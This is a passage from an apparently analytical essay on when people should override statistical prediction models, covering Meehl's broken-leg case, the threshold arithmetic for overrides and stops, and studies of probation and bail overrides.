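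Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. The models of the judges therefore succeeded mostly because they added up the cues consistently and in the right direction, and the judges' particular weights contributed little. The gap in the last row is less certain than it looks, because the admissions committee's figure covers only 23 students.

Roughly chosen weights work because different weightings of the same facts produce similar rankings. Take two facts, X and Y, that each have a variance of 1 and whose correlation is 0.5. Suppose the best formula is X + 2Y, but someone reverses the weights to get 2X + Y. The covariance of the two formulas is 6.5 and each has a variance of 7, so their correlation is 6.5/7, or 0.93. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the reversed formula has a correlation of 0.93 × 0.50, or 0.46. Equal weights, X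 + Y, would give 0.49.

Someone who gets the direction of Y wrong and uses X − Y does much worse, with a correlation slightly below zero. The argument also weakens when the facts are negatively correlated, because a case that ranks high on one then tends to rank low on the other. Even if X and Y were merely unrelated, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y would drop from 0.93 to 0.80.

Fitted weights are best in principle, but chance distorts them when there are few cases. According to Dawes, they need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. Fitted weights clearly won in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 cases per cue, while the studies of grades had nine. An organization with a few dozen past cases can therefore build a usable rule by choosing sensible cues and adding them up with equal weights.

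Choosing which facts to use still takes expertise. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for and whether it raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining what they find. One of his examples is the pathologists whose separate ratings predicted survival even though their overall judgments did not.

### Base rates and missing feedback

People also tend to neglect the base rate when a case has striking features. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will become violent, and that 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980 show a warning sign. Only 16 of the 114 patients with the sign, or 14 percent, will become violent. A clinician who notices that most violent patients show the sign may put the risk far higher. A formula fitted to past cases avoids this error because the rarity of violence is part of the data.

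*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that Meehl thought base-rate neglect partly explained the clinicians' poor record. The lens model doesn't capture all of the resulting error because r, like the AUC, stays the same if a clinician overestimates every patient's risk by the same amount.

Experience could correct these errors if people learned how their cases turned out, but often they don't. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) point out in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that patients switch doctors or don't return, and that managers cannot always tell whether their feedback is accurate.

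Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Dawes describes a milder case, in which a waiter expects a small tip from a table, gives it less attention and then gets a small tip.

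Even accurate feedback may teach little when the outcome depends partly on chance. Across the learning experiments Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, but there was no evidence that hearing the outcome of each case helped. This seems to conflict with the finding that members of the public predicted reoffending better when they got feedback. Those participants may have learned how often people reoffend, which can raise the share of correct predictions without improving how they weighed the cues.

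### The case for experts

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experienced practitioners at work, thinks comparisons with formulas miss much of what experts do. He and his colleagues interviewed fire crew commanders, who have to act before they can compare options. They usually considered only one plan. They recognized the type of fire from more than a decade of experience, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or thought of another.

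In another study from this tradition, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A formula built from the published signs would have left out the unpublished ones.

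Researchers in Klein's tradition also stress that a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. A burning building may offer none of these. However, these researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare them with less skilled practitioners, not with a formula. Their studies are good evidence that the skill exists, but they don't establish that the commander or nurse would beat a rule with the same information. Researchers wrote down the signs the nurses relied on and used them to train new nurses, and a rule could use those signs too.

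The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends human judgment on different grounds, arguing that experts who rely on one or two facts are not necessarily reasoning badly. When data are scarce and the future is uncertain, a simple heuristic can predict at least as well as a complicated formula because it has fewer weights to get wrong. With one such heuristic, take-the-best, a person compares two options on the most useful cue and moves to the next cue only if the first does not distinguish them.

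A bankruptcy study that Dawes describes fits this view. Forty-three loan officers judged which of 60 firms would fail within three years, and on average they classified about 74 percent correctly. Linear formulas classified about 78 percent correctly. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for 80 percent, and only nine officers did better. But the study also shows that Gigerenzer's argument is a limited defense of discretion. The officers had asked for five financial ratios, and on average they did worse than a statistical rule that applied one ratio mechanically.

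Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds a person of similar cases and the person draws the answer from memory. They had expected to disagree before writing together, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. Intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for reliable cues to exist and the person has had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

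An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular in this sense because good players can learn to recognize favorable bets, even though they lose many of them. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, and decades of experience do not help forecasters. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select personnel. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others.

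A person who meets both conditions may still do worse than a rule. Kahneman and Klein accept that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still worse than a linear formula. They expect rules to have a clear advantage when the cues are weak, because people struggle to detect weak patterns and apply them consistently. They expect the same when the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention lapses. An employer whose staff meet both conditions therefore has good reason to test whether their overrides beat the rule before relying on them.

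### Questions to ask about a job

How sure an expert feels is not a reliable test, since wrong intuitions can feel just as convincing as right ones. These questions are more useful:

- Do the facts available at the time predict the outcome at all? If neither experienced staff nor a formula has ever done much better than guessing, more experience is unlikely to help.
- How soon does the person learn what happened? An anesthesiologist usually finds out within minutes, whereas someone who selects officer cadets may wait years.
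- Does the person learn about the cases that went the other way? An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but rarely hears about those it rejected.
- Can the decision bring about the outcome it predicts? If a school gives more help to the students it expects to succeed, their success is weak evidence that it chose well.
- Has the person practiced this exact task? An analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.
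- Do experienced people do better than beginners when someone checks their predictions against outcomes? A good reputation among colleagues does not answer this.
- Does the person give the same answer when the same file comes back a few weeks later, without the earlier answer attached? If not, at least part of the judgment is noise.

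## Working out when an override pays

Someone who predicts worse than a model on average can still know that the model is wrong about the case at hand. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) retells an example from Meehl's 1954 book that researchers now call the broken-leg case. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on a Friday. But this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance close to zero.

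Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He imagined a sociologist who had built and checked the formula on 750 cases without seeing a broken leg. The formula could not give weight to a fact that never appeared in its data. The sociologist could still use the fact with confidence, because everyone knows, without any study of moviegoers, that people who can barely move seldom go out. Meehl advised going against a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

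The broken leg is a good reason to override because it is rare, decisive, easy to observe and missing from the formula. If it were common, the sociologist would have had the data to include it. If it made an outing only a little less likely, the professor would probably still go, since he starts at 90 percent. If observers often disagreed about whether a leg was broken, some of them would override by mistake. And if the formula already took the leg into account, overriding would count it twice.

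In a later version of the story, Grove and Meehl put the professor in a hip cast. They point out that it is nearly certain both that he has the cast and that it keeps him from walking. Anyone can see the cast, and psychologists of every school agree on its effect. A parole board that departs from a formula because a prisoner has a supportive family usually lacks both kinds of certainty. It may be wrong about the family, and it is unlikely to know how much a supportive family lowers the risk.

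Grove and Meehl accept that there may be a great many facts that are individually rare but together could make the formula wrong about a sizable group of cases. A designer cannot cover them all in advance, because even ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will have too few past cases to support an estimate. Other facts never reach the training data, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that even a very sophisticated algorithm may not be able to replace the people who know them.

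### Why people find too many exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can override a rule seem to find too many exceptions, and so reverse more correct predictions than incorrect ones. They thought clinicians might outperform the rule if they overrode it more cautiously, but nobody had tested this properly. Later evidence from the courts fits their warning. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

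Grove and Meehl reach a similar conclusion by arithmetic. When a clinician and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. In the studies they seldom were, so Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. But many of the studies ended in a tie, so a safer inference is that the departures are right no more than about half the time.

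The argument also has little bearing on deliberate overrides. In most of these studies the clinicians were not responding to the formula, and Grove and Meehl concede that many of the disagreements probably arose because clinicians weighted ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Some clinicians may have had a few excellent broken-leg reasons for disagreeing, but their other errors hid the benefit. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding, not a ban. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated broken-leg disagreements from those caused by poor weighting.

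Experiments in which people see the rule are more relevant. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment on baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told participants that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70 percent of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer, whether or not they knew much about baseball. Those who knew more did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often. They could presumably think of more reasons why a player might be an exception. Dawes and colleagues cite similar results from psychiatric diagnosis, though they acknowledge that researchers had tested only a few settings.

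A reason for an override can look exceptional because the person is considering one case at a time. When the psychology department at the University of Oregon decided to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores, Dawes told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed. He then secretly included some who had failed the screening but seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The trial showed only that the committee would have rejected these applicants anyway; it didn't test whether they would have done badly as students. But if the committee had seen one of their files alone, it might well have treated the strength as an exceptional reason to override the cut-off.

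Recht objects that comparisons between experts and statistical rules favor the rule almost by definition, because they score both on average accuracy. Suppose 70 percent of people with the same recorded facts reoffend. Predicting that all of them will reoffend is right 70 percent of the time, and nobody who has only those facts can expect to do better. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows more. The broken leg distinguishes between people whose records look the same, so someone who can see it may beat the best possible rule based on those records, even on average accuracy.

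Some defenders of clinical judgment went further and denied that we can learn anything about an individual from averages. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, whatever proportion of similar delinquents do. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between two revolvers. One has bullets in one of its six chambers and the other in five. The prisoner will certainly either live or die, but would be foolish not to care which revolver to pick up. An official deciding a single case likewise has to go by the probabilities.

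### When to replace a recommendation

Suppose a decision has two options and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Let p be the probability that the model's recommendation is wrong, given everything the person knows, including the recommendation itself and the model's record. Accepting the recommendation leads to a mistake with probability p. Overriding it leads to a mistake with probability 1 − p, because the other option is wrong whenever the recommendation is right. The person should therefore override the recommendation only if it is more likely wrong than right, which means p is greater than one half.

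Overriding a good model takes strong evidence. If the model is right in about 80 percent of similar cases, the odds start at four to one in its favor. To reverse them, a new fact has to be more than four times as common in cases where the model is wrong as in similar cases where it is right. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the fact has to be more than 19 times as common. A hip cast easily meets either standard for predicting whether someone will go out. A parolee's sullen manner probably doesn't meet even the lower one, and few officers could say how often they had seen it in people who stayed out of trouble.

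Whether to override a model depends on the case, so a person's average accuracy doesn't settle the question. Suppose a parole officer and a model disagree about 100 cases. In 40 of them, the officer has learned something from a phone call to the parolee's family, and she is right in 30. In the other 60, she is going by the parolee's manner, and she is right in 15. The model is right in the remaining 55, so it is more accurate overall. But if she overrode it only when she had learned something by phone, she would correct 30 errors and introduce 10, making the decisions more accurate than the model's alone.

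Now suppose she is right in 25 of the 60 cases where she relies on manner. She is then right in 55 of the 100 disagreements, so she is more accurate than the model overall. But she should still accept its recommendation in those 60 cases, because overriding it would correct 25 errors and introduce 35. Being more accurate than the model on average is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify an override.

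People may not separate their reasons in this way. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. Someone who gave the model two-thirds of the weight would handle the broken leg badly. If the model put the chance of a trip to the movies at 90 percent and the person put it at 2 percent, the average would be about 61 percent, and the person would still predict that the professor will go. On an ordinary Friday, averaging would pull the model's good prediction toward the person's worse one. It would be better to ignore the model almost completely when the professor has a broken leg and follow it on an ordinary Friday.

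### How false alarms use up the gains

Even someone who is good at spotting broken legs can make decisions worse overall, because ordinary cases far outnumber broken-leg cases. For example, a model might judge 1,000 cases with two options each. It is wrong in all 20 cases that have a broken-leg fact and right in about 80 percent of the other 980. The person catches 15 of the 20 broken-leg cases but also overrides 49 of the ordinary ones (5 percent), for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. On average, these overrides correct 15 errors in the broken-leg cases but add a net 29 in the ordinary ones.

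| | Cases | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-leg cases | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases | 980 | 49 | about 10 | about 39 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 64 | about 25 | about 39 |

The model is right in about 80 percent of the 49 ordinary cases, so overriding it there turns about 39 correct recommendations into errors. The overrides also correct about 10 wrong recommendations by luck, for a net loss of about 29 cases. That outweighs the 15 cases the person gains, and accuracy falls from 78.4 percent to about 77 percent. The person probably wouldn't feel like a failure, because the 15 catches are memorable and the new errors look like any other mistakes.

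To find the highest false-alarm rate at which the overrides still break even, let a be the model's accuracy on ordinary cases. Each ordinary override loses a correct recommendation with probability a and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 − a, for an average loss of 2a − 1. With 980 ordinary cases and a false-alarm rate of f, the total loss is 980 × f × (2a − 1). Setting this equal to the 15 cases gained gives

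f = 15 / (980 × (2a − 1))

When a is 0.80, f is about 2.6 percent, or 25 ordinary cases. The person then makes 40 overrides, and 20 of them are right (the 15 catches and five of the 25 false alarms). The overrides break even when exactly half of them are right, as the rule for a single case implies.

A more accurate model leaves less room for careless overrides. If it is 95 percent accurate on ordinary cases, the break-even rate falls to about 1.7 percent, because a careless override is more likely to spoil a correct recommendation. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* asks readers whether they could improve their chances of winning by overruling a chess program rated 3300, far above any human player. They almost certainly couldn't, because the program plays better than they do and has the whole board as input, so there is no broken leg for them to notice. An accurate model in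 a hospital or a court may still be missing facts, but people there have to be more selective about acting on them.

The example assumes that the ordinary overrides are scattered at random. If the person tends to override where the model is weak, the losses are smaller. If the model were right in only 60 percent of the 49 ordinary cases, overriding them would lose a net 10 cases, which the 15 catches would more than offset. With more than two options, however, fewer of the ordinary overrides would be right by luck. If none were, the break-even rate for the 80 percent model would fall from 2.6 to 1.9 percent.

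### When a stop makes sense and a replacement does not

Wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly replacing it are seldom equally harmful in practice. If the first causes a loss of 50 and the second a loss of 10, replacing the recommendation is better when 50 × p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong. The threshold for p is one in six, or about 17 percent, compared with one half when the losses are equal.

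A stop can make sense at a much lower probability. It has a cost, such as the delay while a colleague looks at the case, but it avoids a harm if the recommendation is wrong. The expected benefit is the probability of a harmful error multiplied by the harm avoided. It pays to stop when

probability of a harmful error > cost of stopping / harm avoided

If stopping does 1 unit of harm and the error would do 50, the threshold for stopping is a 1 in 50, or 2 percent, chance of error. Someone who stopped only cases right at this threshold would be wrong 49 times out of 50 on average, and would still prevent as much harm as they caused.

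Suppose a model recommends drug A over drug B, and giving the patient the wrong one would do 50 units of harm. Something the patient mentioned makes the pharmacist think there is a 10 percent chance that A is the wrong one. Giving A then has an expected harm of 0.10 × 50, or 5, while switching to B has an expected harm of 0.90 × 50, or 45. Holding the prescription while a doctor checks it does 1 unit of harm, the least of the three, so the pharmacist's doubt justifies a check but not a switch to B.

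This assumes that the doctor always finds the right answer. If the check catches only half of the errors, stopping to check prevents half as much harm, and the threshold doubles to 4 percent. The person must also be able to stop the action in time, which may be difficult with AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

A low threshold can also point to a problem with the model as a whole. In the example with 1,000 cases, the model is wrong about 20 percent of ordinary cases. If each of those errors did 50 units of harm and each stop did 1, staff should stop every case, even the ordinary ones. Such an organization should have someone review every recommendation, or find a better model, rather than wait for staff to notice exceptions. Stopping only some cases is useful when the risk in an ordinary case is below the threshold and a particular fact raises it above.

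### Four questions about a reason

Few people can say whether the probability of an error is 10 or 20 percent, but they can usually explain why they doubt the model. Four questions help to show whether their reason is like the one in the broken leg case.

**Is the fact already in the model?** If a risk score counts past convictions, an officer who raises it because a man has many convictions is counting them twice. People can avoid this only if they know what the model uses. A language model can be given a fact and still apply the rules to it wrongly, so checking that the fact was in the file is not enough. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading language models on an invented law about certifying spacecraft crews, in which some exceptions overrode others. The models had the applicant's details but misapplied the exceptions. They had the most trouble with a clause that exempted any pilot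 with at least 1,000 flight hours from the flight readiness requirement.

Errors like this may be uncommon when the exceptions are simpler. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested language models on documented exceptions to professional rules, 3.5 percent of the relevant responses missed an exception that applied, and 1.3 percent invoked one that did not. The models' more common error was sticking to the general rule, whereas Dawes, Faust and Meehl worried about people who depart from it too readily. When an exception is written down, a person can check the model's answer against the text, which is a much better basis for an override than a hunch.

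**Can people observe the fact reliably?** Two officers looking at the same man will agree about whether he is in a hip cast, but may disagree about whether he is remorseful. A supervisor can test this by having a second person record the fact without seeing what the first one wrote. If the two often disagree, overrides based on the fact will depend partly on who handles the case.

**Is its effect known?** The person needs grounds for thinking that the fact changes the outcome in a particular direction, and by enough to cross the threshold. Grove and Meehl give the example of life insurance, where an examining physician supplies facts about the applicant, but the insurer follows a strong actuarial finding if the physician's recommendation conflicts with it. The physician can be excellent at detecting a heart murmur without knowing how much it shortens life. To justify a stop, the person needs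 to know only that the fact makes a harmful error likely enough to make checking worthwhile.

**Does the reason for the override recur often enough to add to the model?** If so, an override is at best a temporary fix. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues for changing an algorithm that ignores something a decision must take into account. Dawes and colleagues give similar advice about facts that clinicians think a model is missing. Some grounds for overriding the federal probation tool, such as persistent violence and mental health issues, come up often enough for the courts to add them to the formula and test them. The courts might still want to supervise some of these people more closely whatever their risk, but that is a policy decision that doesn't depend on an officer's prediction.

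Whether overrides pay depends on whether the model's errors share a cause, as well as how many there are. If the 20 broken-leg cases in the example all involve the same fact, the organization should add an exception to the model, which would then catch all 20 without anyone having to notice them. Until then, staff can override when that fact is present and record the results. If the cases involve 20 different facts that each come up once, the organization has no such exception to add and must rely on people who can recognize these cases without overriding too many of the other 980.

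## What overrides have done in criminal justice

Probation services and courts often record both the risk level a tool assigned and the level staff chose instead, so researchers can check which predicted better. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 such studies of eight tools, for adults and for young people. In the studies that separately analyzed people whose risk levels were overridden, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. Staff had overridden the tool where they thought it was wrong, and their changes made the ranking of these people worse.

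That average combines two kinds of override. Some reflect an officer's judgment of an individual, while others follow a policy that encourages officers to apply overrides to almost everyone convicted of a certain crime. The largest American study reports the two separately.

### The federal probation study

Cohen and colleagues examined the first PCRA assessments of 259,571 people under federal supervision, made between 2012 and 2017. An officer scores each person on 15 items, and the total places the person at one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. The researchers then looked for new arrests over the next 24 months.

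Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent. They raised it in about 99 percent of these cases, and they moved nearly half of the overridden people who had scored low straight to high. Yet only 15.0 percent of the overridden group were rearrested, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone in the study.

The PCRA had done fairly well at sorting the people whose risk levels officers overrode. The rearrest rate was 7.0 percent for those who scored low, 18.7 percent for low/moderate and 27.9 percent for moderate. Only 33 people had scored high. Under the officers' levels, the rates were 7.5 percent for low/moderate and 16.9 percent for both moderate and high, so the top two levels no longer separated people by risk.

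The courts' policy lists grounds for policy overrides, such as a sex offense. Officers may also make discretionary overrides for other reasons.

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The policy made an AUC near 0.5 almost inevitable for the sex offense cases, so the figure of 0.51 does not show that officers were guessing. Officers moved 93 percent of this group to high. The AUC counts two people at the same level as half a correct ranking, so putting nearly everyone at one level gives a result close to 0.5. Only 819 people in the group ended up below high. Even if police had arrested none of them, the AUC could not have been higher than about 0.54.

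*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* covers 58,524 people over one year. Among those whom officers had moved to the high-risk category because of a sex offense, 9 percent were arrested, compared with 32 percent of those who had scored high.

The policy advised officers to place people convicted of sex offenses at the high level while investigating them, and then to lower the level for anyone who turned out not to be a serious danger. Neither comparison accounts for this purpose. Used that way, the override is closer to a stop than to a replacement. According to Cohen and colleagues, the courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now finish a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

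The discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' own judgment. For these overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63, a much smaller loss than the overall one. Cohen and colleagues also describe a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio in which the decline was not statistically significant.

Other results are less favorable to the staff. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode the tool in 15.4 percent of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1 percent of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted worse than the original ones. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) mentions a study in which overrides improved prediction, but that study had only 19 overrides. Discretionary overrides may do little harm, but the larger studies give no sign that they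 help.

### The reasons officers gave

Federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, and a supervisor had to approve it. Cohen and colleagues sorted the reasons for 11,502 of these overrides. The most common was a substance abuse problem, which officers gave in 25 percent of cases. Mental health came next at 14 percent, followed by failure to comply with supervision and a violent history or tendency, at 12 percent each.

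More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, including drug use, criminal record and employment, so officers were often counting the same facts twice. The written explanations suggest that some did this knowingly because they thought the tool gave too little weight to, for example, a long addiction. If they were right, the formula should have been changed.

*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern among 597 young people in Québec. Staff overrode the tool in about a third of cases, and they were more likely to raise the risk level for those who already scored high on criminal history, peer relations, personality or attitudes. The overrides did not improve prediction.

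Some officers overrode the risk level for reasons other than prediction. About 9 percent of the federal overrides cited location monitoring, and others cited the collection of fines. Both take up an officer's time, and a higher level may have been the simplest way to allow for the extra work. Similarly, Frechette and Lussier, who studied the records of 15,744 people in Québec, think that staff override when the level seems wrong for managing a person, even if it is a reasonable prediction. Unsurprisingly, overrides made for such reasons don't predict rearrest, but they leave the person with a risk level that other staff may read as a prediction.

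Staff may also override when the score falls just short of the next level. Frechette and Lussier describe earlier studies that found this pattern, though one found it only for downward overrides. A small piece of extra information could reasonably change the result in these cases, but a vague impression is also enough to change it.

### Whether supervision hides good overrides

Acting on an override can make it look wrong, as with clinicians' predictions of violence. When an officer correctly reclassifies a man as high risk, the closer supervision that follows may keep him out of trouble.

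Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 percent under both sets of levels, so the overrides merely "re-shuffled" the same cases. This doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers sorted the same 27,480 people and their arrests in two ways. The totals would match whether closer supervision had prevented no arrests or thousands.

It is more useful to compare people whose scored risk level was overridden with people who had the same scored level but no override. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* gives arrest rates for both groups and how often officers were in contact with them or with people who knew them.

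| Scored level | Contacts a month, no override | Contacts a month, moved to high | Arrested within a year, no override | Arrested within a year, moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 3.7 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 3.3 | – | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers moved from low to high risk had an arrest rate of 4.2 percent, compared with 32 percent for those who had scored high, although officers contacted both groups about equally often. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, supervision would have to have worked far better on the first group to explain that gap. It may have worked somewhat better, since probation offices paid for treatment for 81 percent of the low-scoring people with sex offense overrides, compared with 49 percent of the people who had scored high.

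The table can't rule out a weaker version of the objection, in which the officers picked out people who were slightly more dangerous than their scores implied and closer supervision then reduced their arrests. For example, 6 percent of them might have been arrested under ordinary supervision, and the extra contacts brought that down to 4.2 percent. But the benefit of supervision would have to cancel the extra danger almost exactly at three different levels, which seems unlikely. Closer supervision could also increase arrests, because officers who see someone more often may notice more new offenses.

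Most of the people who moved from low to high did so because of a sex offense, so the table reflects the policy more than officers' own judgment. The people who moved up only one level, from low to low/moderate, are better evidence of that judgment, since about seven in ten of those overrides were discretionary. Officers contacted them 1.6 times a month instead of 1.1, and 3.6 percent were arrested, about the same as the 4.0 percent of low-scoring people without an override. Supervision increased so little that it is hard to argue that these people were much more dangerous and that the extra contact kept their arrests down.

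Officers may worry less about arrests in general than about rare, serious crimes. Among low-scoring people, the rate of arrest for violence, including sexual assault, was 0.6 percent whether officers left them at low or moved them to high. But that is only about eight of the 1,272 people moved to high, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

A probation service could settle the question by granting some override requests and refusing others at random. Without such a trial, there is strong evidence that most people moved to the high-risk category did not belong there, but weaker evidence that officers had noticed nothing relevant.

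### Moving people down

When an officer lowers someone's level, that person gets less supervision. If supervision prevents crime, he becomes more likely to be arrested, which makes the override look worse than it was. Even so, the few downward overrides in the federal data look good.

Officers used their discretion to move 175 people down to low from scores of low/moderate or above. Within 24 months, 17 of them (9.7 percent) were rearrested. Among people with discretionary overrides, the rearrest rate was 20.6 percent for those who had scored low/moderate and higher for those who had scored moderate. If the 175 had been typical of the levels they came from, at least 36 would have been rearrested. The officers seem to have known something about these people that the score did not reflect.

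*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* has a similar result, but for a very small group. Of 62 people whom officers moved from low/moderate to low risk, 6.5 percent were arrested within a year, compared with 10.9 percent of those who stayed at low/moderate, a difference of about three people in a group of 62.

Cohen and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Guay and Parent of 3,646 people in Canada, with 144 downward overrides and 93 upward ones. The AUC for the overridden people fell, but Guay and Parent report that upward and downward overrides produced different results, so the overall decline doesn't show that both kinds failed.

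If downward overrides are better, the reason may be that officers need more confidence to make them. An officer who lowers a man's level may have to explain her decision if he commits a serious crime. If she raises it needlessly, he gets a few more visits and nobody finds out that they were unnecessary. She may therefore raise levels on a vague worry but lower them only for something close to a broken-leg case, such as Orton and colleagues' example of a person who scores high but is physically incapacitated.

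Cohen and colleagues think officers should use overrides sparingly, but they do not recommend banning them. They warn that officers who lose the power to override might ignore the tool's levels, or adjust their answers on its 15 items until it gives the level they want. Adjusting the answers would be worse than an open override, because nobody could then compare the officer's judgment with the tool's result.

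### When the decision hides the outcome

Researchers could compare the federal officers with the PCRA because everyone in the study was living in the community and could be arrested whatever risk level the officer had chosen. Bail decisions are harder to study because researchers can see whether a defendant misses a court date or is arrested again only if the judge releases him. They can't observe what a detained defendant would have done. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

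It is hard to test an algorithm that would have released people whom judges detained, because no one can observe what those people would have done if released. Researchers could look only at the people whom both the judges and the algorithm would have released, but this would make the algorithm look better than it is. Those people are likely to be safer, since the judges have already detained the ones they thought dangerous.

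Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points system rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested for a new crime, both from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for anyone rated 6 for new crime. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

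Some of these overrides reflected how strict the judge was rather than a different prediction of risk. A strict judge may agree with the algorithm about who is most dangerous but want to detain more people. She will also tend to see less misconduct among those she releases because she releases fewer. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues shifted the algorithm's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. Any remaining difference in misconduct must come from which defendants each would release.

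The researchers still needed to know how defendants released under the algorithm would have behaved, including those the judges had detained. To estimate this, they relied on the judges' rotating shifts, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released a larger share than others.

For example, suppose that judges who release 80 percent of the people with scores below a certain cut-off see misconduct by 14 percent of those they release, and that judges who release 90 percent of this group see misconduct by 16 percent. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18 percent if the algorithm released the whole group. If a judge releases as many people overall as the algorithm would and sees a misconduct rate of 20 percent, her rate is two percentage points worse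 than the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for cut-offs that covered the range of the judges' release rates.

The method depends on the line continuing in roughly the same direction beyond the judges' actual release rates. At most cut-offs, many judges released nearly everyone, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the near-random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

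### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

In this comparison, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing their overrides at random. Random overrides of a useful algorithm reduce accuracy, as the break-even rule implies.

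These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues repeat the main findings in the abstract of the article published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

This is stronger evidence against overrides than the probation studies. Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily defend a bad prediction by citing another aim. The results were also similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, so the judges were not simply concentrating on the most serious outcome.

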